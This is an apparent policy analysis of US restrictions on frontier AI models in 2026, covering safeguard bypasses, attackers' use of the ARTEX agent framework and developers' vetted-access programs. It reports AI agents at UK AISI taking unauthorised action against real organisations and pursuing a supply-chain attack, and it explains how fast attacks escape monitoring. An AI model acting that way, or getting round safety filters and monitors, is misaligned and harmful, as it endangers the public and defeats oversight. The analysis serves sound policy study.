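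Reports about ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing network security with AI agents, offer some evidence of which models attackers choose. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, but users can connect it to Claude, GPT or Chinese models. The FBI warned on November 13, 2026, that attackers had been using it since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' systems the FBI analyzed. DeepSeek's Flash models dominated because they were capable enough and fairly cheap, and had no observable guardrails against requests presented as security testing.

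These attackers apparently did well without the strongest American models. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports the security company CrowdStrike's estimate that a Chinese group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. Critics of the June order could reasonably ask what restricting Fable 5 achieves when attackers can do this with other models.

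Officials could instead conclude from the same facts that attackers may have chosen DeepSeek because the filters on Claude and GPT worked. If so, a bypass would give attackers a better tool than the one they have. The FBI cited both cost and missing guardrails, so its explanation fits either view. The choices of attackers who are content with cheap models are also weak evidence of what an intelligence agency would use to break into a well-defended network.

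Any advantage may be temporary. Haigh expects open models to have cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, because UK AISI's measurements put them only months behind. The premise of an order may therefore no longer be true a year after officials issue it.

### Whether the developer notices in time

Anthropic's investigators noticed the GTG-1002 campaign in mid-September 2025. At the campaign's peak, Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second, and such a volume probably helps a developer detect an attack. Monitoring allowed Anthropic to identify the attackers, but it did not prevent every breach, and some victims lost data.

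ARTEX leaves developers even less time to respond. Some intrusions took under three hours to go from initial targeting to privileged access, which gives control over important parts of a system. The tool can work with models from different companies, so one developer may see only part of an attack. If the attacker runs a downloaded model privately, nobody else sees the requests.

Amazon learned about some of this activity from its decoy systems, which recorded ARTEX agents between October 3 and November 5. The company could not verify what the agents claimed to have done elsewhere, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). The article also corrects other coverage by noting that the "more than 2,250" customers linked to one attack were targets of attempted sign-ins, not confirmed victims.

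The FBI's public warning came about three months after the earliest known attacks with ARTEX. Detection took at most that long, and the FBI and the companies may have known much earlier.

An incident at UK AISI shows that close supervision can miss the start of an attack too. On July 28, its security monitoring found data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. Its AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations without permission, and UK AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. No malicious user was involved, but even specialists who knew the models were dangerous discovered the problem only after the agents had acted.

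Monitoring helps more the longer an attack takes. Suppose, for illustration, that in each hour of an attack the developer has a 20% chance of noticing it and closing the account. The chance that an attack lasting *t* hours finishes before the account is closed is then 0.8^*t*.

| Length of attack | Comparable case | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | The fastest ARTEX intrusions took less | 51% |
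| 5.3 hours | A GPT-6.2 Astra run reported by TRT Haber | 31% |
| 15.4 hours | GPT-6.2 Astra's median in Zero Energy | 3% |
| 42.6 hours | GPT-6 Astra's median in Zero Energy | Less than 0.01% |

Real detection rates are unknown and would vary with the attack, but the table shows why faster models strengthen the fifth premise. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over a third as long as GPT-6 Astra, so monitoring that would probably have stopped the older model might be too slow for its successor. Classifiers that block requests as they arrive avoid this delay, but the premise concerns an attacker who has already got past them.

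### Nationality as a stand-in for danger

Even if the first five premises are true, the argument also requires that a restriction keep out the dangerous users. The June order sorted people mainly by nationality, which works badly in three cases.

A Canadian engineer who builds Anthropic's filters, for example, works for a company that knows who she is, controls what she can use and can watch for unusual behavior. The order still barred her from Mythos 5 for two weeks, unless she was a lawful permanent resident. Officials could point out that foreign governments sometimes pressure their citizens abroad, for example through relatives at home. That would justify a closer look at employees with sensitive access, including Americans with family in such countries, but it hardly justifies excluding every Canadian.

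By contrast, the order's license requirement would not have applied to an American criminal in Ohio using Fable 5, even if he planned to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom. Such a user lost access because Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, but he could have kept using them if the company had been able to check nationality.

An adversary with a stolen account also passes a nationality check if the account belongs to an American. Theft of access to AI models is already happening on a large scale. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon found a campaign in which thieves used stolen keys to get AI computing, which they used to search for more credentials. A nationality rule would make American accounts more valuable to such thieves, and the foreign intelligence services that officials worried about most are among the groups best able to get them.

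Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has a million users, 600,000 of them foreign, and that 100 of the users are attackers, 90 of them foreign. A nationality rule that worked perfectly would exclude about 6,700 legitimate users for each attacker it stopped. If 60 of the foreign attackers got American accounts, the rule would stop only 30 and exclude about 20,000 legitimate users for each. In both cases, it would not affect the ten domestic attackers.

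Nationality may be a reasonable first clue when officials are worried about espionage, because people who work for foreign intelligence services are usually foreign. A nationality rule can also slow down adversaries by forcing them to steal an account, and every theft creates a chance of detection. But Commerce used nationality as the criterion in June at least partly because it was using export law, which concerns transfers to foreign countries and people. When Lutnick allowed trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on June 26, he included their foreign employees, so by then Commerce was relying on its assessment of the organization instead of employees' nationality.

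### What defenders, customers and allies lose

The security experts who wrote to Lutnick in June argued that the order took a valuable tool from defenders while adversaries kept advancing. An attacker who ignores the law can use a stolen account or another model, but a hospital's security team will obey the restriction. The order could therefore leave many of the people it was meant to protect without the tool, while inconveniencing only some attackers.

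SecurityWeek notes, however, that many of the letter's signatories regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits and training. If those models can do most of what attackers want, they can also do much of what defenders want, so losing Fable 5 for 18 days may have harmed defenders fairly little. The experts cannot easily claim both that Mythos-class models barely help attackers and that defenders suffer badly without them. They could still argue that even a small loss is unjustified if the order prevents no attacks.

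Refusals can also hurt defenders. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which Senator Schiff's office published, five Democratic senators point out that the company that OpenAI's models broke into in July had to rely on a Chinese model to investigate, because American models refused too many of its requests for help with digital forensics. The filters caused this harm, not an access restriction, but it shows what could happen if developers made their filters stricter to avoid another order like the one in June.

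The order also affected allies who could have helped find bypasses. Straight Arrow reports that UK AISI, for example, lost access to Mythos. If the filters were the problem, the order had a serious drawback, because it excluded some of the people best qualified to test them.

Customers may remember the 18-day shutdown long after it ended. The senators argue that companies will avoid relying on American models for important work if the government can withdraw access without notice, and that some will choose Chinese models instead. They note that one Chinese AI lab's stock price roughly doubled after the June order. This is weak evidence at most, because many things can move a stock price and the letter does not show that customers switched.

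Officials would answer that all these harms can be reversed by restoring customers' access, while nobody can undo a successful attack on the banking system. This is a good argument for a brief emergency order when the facts are unclear. It becomes weaker the longer the order lasts, because officials have more time to test the bypass and the harms keep growing.

### How legislators argue

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked GAO to run its covert tests. When GAO published the results in November 2026, she said a terrorist could leave an AI platform with "a concrete playbook for how to carry out a deadly attack", according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* (2026). She called for legislation and promised that one of her first hearings as incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee would examine the risks.

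Her description somewhat overstates what the tests showed. MeriTalk (2026) reports that GAO's investigators assembled the plans themselves, using outside sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots' answers. GAO judged the plans largely viable but said the success of an actual attack would depend on other circumstances. One plan put roads in the wrong place (CBS News), an error that a less experienced person might not have noticed.

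Hassan's concern also fits poorly with a rule about foreigners. The person she describes could be an American, and the danger she identifies exists on all four platforms. She proposes a law that makes AI safer, not a ban on particular users. She had responded similarly to the GTG-1002 campaign. In a letter published by her office, she and Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, called for a robust federal response to foreign adversaries' use of autonomous AI.

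Warner, whose account of the NSA exercise is the most alarming evidence for the officials' case, also wanted mandatory testing. On June 3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him that the president's voluntary approach struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Nine days later, the Commerce Department imposed a compulsory restriction on one company.

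Warner then signed the senators' August letter, which his office announced in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Mark Kelly, who had sided with the government in June, also signed. The senators accepted that officials may have had real security concerns, but called their approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked how the administration would distinguish isolated jailbreaks and fixable weaknesses from abilities that create an unacceptable risk.

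Other legislators also focused on what developers should have to do. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, a witness named Ramzanali told Senator Maria Cantwell that voluntary self-certification did not match the scale of the safety and security problem. These legislators largely accept that filters can fail and that the consequences could be serious, and they mostly conclude from this that the government should test models and set clear rules for developers. The first five premises support that conclusion at least as well as they support excluding foreign users.

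### Where the disagreement lies

The evidence is strongest for the premises that critics hardly contested. Anthropic says that Fable 5 has Mythos 5's abilities, and states have already gotten past a developer's safeguards. Later tests have made it much harder to doubt that an unfiltered model could do serious damage. The risk of late detection is real but depends heavily on the kind of attack.

These points apply to several companies' models, so they cannot explain why officials restricted only Anthropic's. Officials said Mythos was more capable than its competitors, while Anthropic and many security experts said Amazon's bypass had not unlocked those extra abilities. Both claims could be true, so the dispute about the danger depends mainly on the fourth premise. Nobody has published a test of Amazon's method on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find.

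The sixth premise has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks the order prevented, or how many flaws defenders failed to fix because of it. Officials would also have to show that excluding foreigners worked better than the alternatives. However dangerous the model was, that rule shut out an Indian security engineer working for a bank but not an American ransomware gang.

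## How access to powerful models is decided

Since the Commerce Department lifted the June order, developers have mostly decided who may use their strongest models by checking users' identities and work. The US government has also gained some influence over who gets new models first.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic gives its Mythos models only to organizations it has approved, through Project Glasswing or its newer verification programs.

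Glasswing users get Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters, so preventing misuse depends on how well Anthropic chooses these users and monitors their activity. The 30-day storage rule normally applies to them too.

Anthropic also tries to lift only the filters that get in the way of a customer's work. For example, the version it planned for biologists kept the cybersecurity filters, so someone who stole a biologist's login would still have to bypass them to get help with hacking.

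### OpenAI's Daybreak program

OpenAI's Daybreak program gives vetted users models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. The program has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for work such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for advanced security testing and research into vulnerabilities, and only organizations can apply for it. The table shows what each level offered in late November 2026.

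| Model | Ordinary user | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Standard filters | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard filters | Standard filters in most cases | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

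The exception in the second row is for Blue users whose organization also has Red approval. They can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra but not from GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent researcher with Blue access gets the same filtered Astra as the public.

OpenAI tested how often its models completed requests for advanced attack work, such as building exploit chains and bypassing login checks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2% for Blue users, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95%.

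Someone who stole a Blue account would therefore get little help with the most dangerous tasks, but someone who stole a Red account would hardly need a jailbreak. The same numbers explain why some security researchers say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays their complaint from TechCrunch.

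### How OpenAI checks identity

An individual who wants Blue access must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. They also need a physical security key, a small device for signing in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the identity check connects the account to a real person, and the key then protects the account from thieves.

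The key holds a secret that nobody can copy to another device, so a stolen password isn't enough to get in. But the key wouldn't stop a thief from taking over a computer where the user is already signed in.

OpenAI can withdraw approval from anyone who removes the key or turns off the required security settings. The vetting program itself may also need checking. OpenAI has had to correct a technical fault in its identity checks, and it removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

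A business goes through a separate company check and then OpenAI's own review. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that Red customers must also have employees sign in through one central company system. This makes it easier to remove someone's access when they leave.

Software that uses the API sends a digital credential, with no person present to touch a security key. By default, OpenAI therefore accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses it has approved for the customer. A criminal who copied the credential could not use it from an unapproved address, but might still use it from inside the customer's network.

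Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access or build it into products for customers. Daybreak approval doesn't exempt them from data storage, and OpenAI still blocks some requests even from Red customers. According to The Vanguard USA, GPT-6 Cyber also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behavior.

These requirements suit a large bank better than a small water company with one overworked technician. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and other support for people who defend essential services.

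### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and a voluntary framework for sharing the most capable models with the government. The process has three steps:

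1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Trump's AI executive order seeks government access to frontier models for 30 days before their release to partners, so the public may wait longer than that. An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

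The NSA decides whether a model is covered based on what it can do in cyberattacks. A biology model that was poor at hacking would therefore not be covered. The order does not mention how well a model's filters work, so a model could be covered whether it had excellent filters or none. Officials could use the 30 days to try to bypass the filters, but the order does not require them to.

The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will pass a classified threshold. It also expects some foreign developers to hesitate before handing a model to an American intelligence agency.

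The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, or the review could be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could also attract attackers.

Section 3 of the order, which sets up this process, states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models. But this statement applies only to section 3, and section 5 does not change the agencies' existing legal powers. Commerce could therefore use export law against Anthropic ten days later without violating the order.

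### What has happened since August

Officials finished the framework by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* the basic facts that outsiders lacked, including which models it covers.

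The best public evidence of how the government uses its influence is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, shortly before the framework was finished. On June 26, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had asked for this limited release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had then approved a broad launch.

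*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that about 100 organizations had early access to restricted models by August, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. It also says the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models. If it did, the instruction did not cover every assessment, because CAISI and UK AISI later published their results for the Chinese model Kimi K3.

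The administration has since added a second voluntary arrangement. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Officials and the companies met on December 3. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The controls are partly meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which could help prevent incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, but they do not determine who may use a model.

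### Whether the voluntary system amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal advocacy group, argues that the government now controls the standards that new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public gets them. It says this amounts to a licensing system that Congress never authorized. Because the rules are secret, the group argues, officials could favor their allies, for example by giving the Republican National Committee a new model before an election but not the Democratic National Committee.

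Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute shares part of this worry. According to Tom's Hardware, he told The Register that government involvement in choosing partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

The administration's formal answer is in the order itself, which states that section 3 creates no licensing requirement. De Mooy also notes that a president cannot create new mandatory rules by executive order unless a law authorizes them. A developer could therefore refuse a review without breaking the law, which it could not do under a real licensing requirement.

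But a company might still feel it has no choice. Kessler's July testimony about the tools BIS could use against companies that did not follow the order's process is strong evidence for the critics, because it ties the voluntary process to a compulsory power. OpenAI's "bad news" also suggests the company would have preferred a different launch. One delayed release doesn't show that the government would block a company that refused, but few companies would want to risk refusing after what happened to Anthropic.

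Other critics think the system is too weak. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for mandatory testing before release because developers can leave a voluntary program at any time. It also argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for reliable testing.

Both criticisms can be true, because a voluntary program backed by an unpredictable threat can put heavy pressure on a company that officials are watching and still miss a careless company that they aren't watching.

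Many of the critics accept that the government sometimes needs to act. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. De Mooy wants a fixed time limit after which a model can be released unless the government invokes a specific legal power. She would also require written reasons and a right of appeal. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that CAISI lead the evaluations, a role the order gives mainly to intelligence and cyber-defense agencies.

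De Mooy's proposals would also help with bypasses. If officials had to state in writing which ability a bypass had unlocked, outside experts could check whether weaker models had the same ability. The government could still keep the bypass method secret.

### Earlier export rules on model weights

The US government has tried a public threshold before. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which put export controls on the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations. The rule exempted open-weight models and made exceptions for many companies based in the United States and allied countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies would have had to start complying with most of it.

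The rule controlled copies of the model, so it addressed a different danger than the June 2026 order did. A developer would have needed a license to send the weights to a data center in many countries, but foreign customers could have queried the model without receiving the weights, so the rule did nothing about jailbreaks. It might have kept weights out of places where they were easier to steal, but the license requirement itself would probably not have deterred thieves.

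Developers can predict how much computing a model's training will take before it starts, so this kind of threshold is easy to apply. De Mooy warns that computing is a poor measure of danger, because better methods can produce the same ability with less of it, and fine-tuning can change what a model does without coming near the threshold. She suggests using the threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely, much as FAR.AI proposes for its Minimal Standard.

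### The UK, the EU and other allies

The UK relies on voluntary testing by AISI, which has also published principles for judging safeguards. The institute can tell a developer that a filter is weak, but it does not decide who may use the model.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American rule. The developer must test such a model against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can ask the developer to fix problems and, if necessary, to restrict or withdraw the model.

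EU law mainly leaves it to developers to fix weak filters. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, and the AI Act does not distinguish between users by nationality.

Neither approach guarantees access to American models, as UK AISI found in June. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about access are quietly moving out of open politics. Conner asks whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

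The senators who wrote in August worried that customers would switch to Chinese models, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that governments might too. Someone worried about bypasses would think it a mistake for a hospital to replace a filtered American model with an open one that has no reliable safeguards, though the hospital would at least know that nobody else could switch off its copy.

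### How people report bypasses

A developer can fix only the bypasses it knows about. Software companies have an established process for the same problem, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately and publishes the details only after the company has fixed it. OpenAI followed this process after using GPT-5.6 Cyber to find two flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. It reported them to Google, which fixed them.

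In a September 2025 post, *From bugs to bypasses*, UK AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far this approach could work for AI safeguards. Anthropic already has a reporting channel for Fable 5, and some companies also pay rewards, known as bug bounties, for reports. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer all ten biology test questions.

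Bounties give skilled people a reason to report a bypass to the developer instead of selling it. But someone who looks for weeks and finds nothing usually earns nothing, and a spy agency may pay far more than the developer for a bypass. A lack of reports could mean that the filter is strong, the reward is too low, or the people who found a bypass kept it to themselves.

A bypass is also harder to disclose than an ordinary flaw in one company's program. The same trick may work on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one of them leaves the others exposed. Publishing the details can be dangerous even after a fix, because readers might find a variation that still works. Developers therefore need a way to warn each other privately.

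Anthropic promised in June to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks. Quick notice lets officials warn likely victims and check the developer's account of how serious the bypass is. However, the June order may discourage reporting, because the model went offline about a day after Amazon's warning. A developer that expects a report to take its model offline has a reason to call a bypass minor, and a competitor has a reason to exaggerate it.

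Officials could reduce this problem by stating beforehand how they will respond to each level of severity. If most reports led to a fix while the model stayed online, developers would have less to fear from sharing them.

### How the rules compare

The table compares five ways of deciding who can use a model. Developers and governments can combine them. For example, a developer might let the government test a model first, then give it to vetted users and finally release a filtered version to the public. The entries on fine-tuning assume that the developer offers it as a service, except in the last row.

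| Who can use the model | Repeated querying | Fine-tuning | Stolen accounts | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public, with filters | Anyone can try, but filters and bans raise the cost | The developer can check examples and keep classifiers running | A thief gets another filtered account, which helps after a ban | The thief can remove the safeguards |
| Vetted users | Fewer people can try, and a ban is harder to get around; some need no bypass | The developer also knows who is training the model | The main weakness, because the thief gets a less filtered model; security keys help | Same as above; vetting has no effect |
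| Domestic users only | Keeps out foreign attackers without a domestic account, but not domestic ones | Same limits on who can try | A stolen domestic account defeats the rule | The rule has no effect on a thief who already has the weights |
| The government first | Helps only if testers find weaknesses and the developer fixes them before release | Testers can check how easily training removes refusals | Delays wider access, but government accounts become targets | Adds another place to protect if the government holds a copy |
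| Anyone, through open weights | No developer can ban the user | The user can train away refusals | Nobody needs an account | Nobody needs to steal them |
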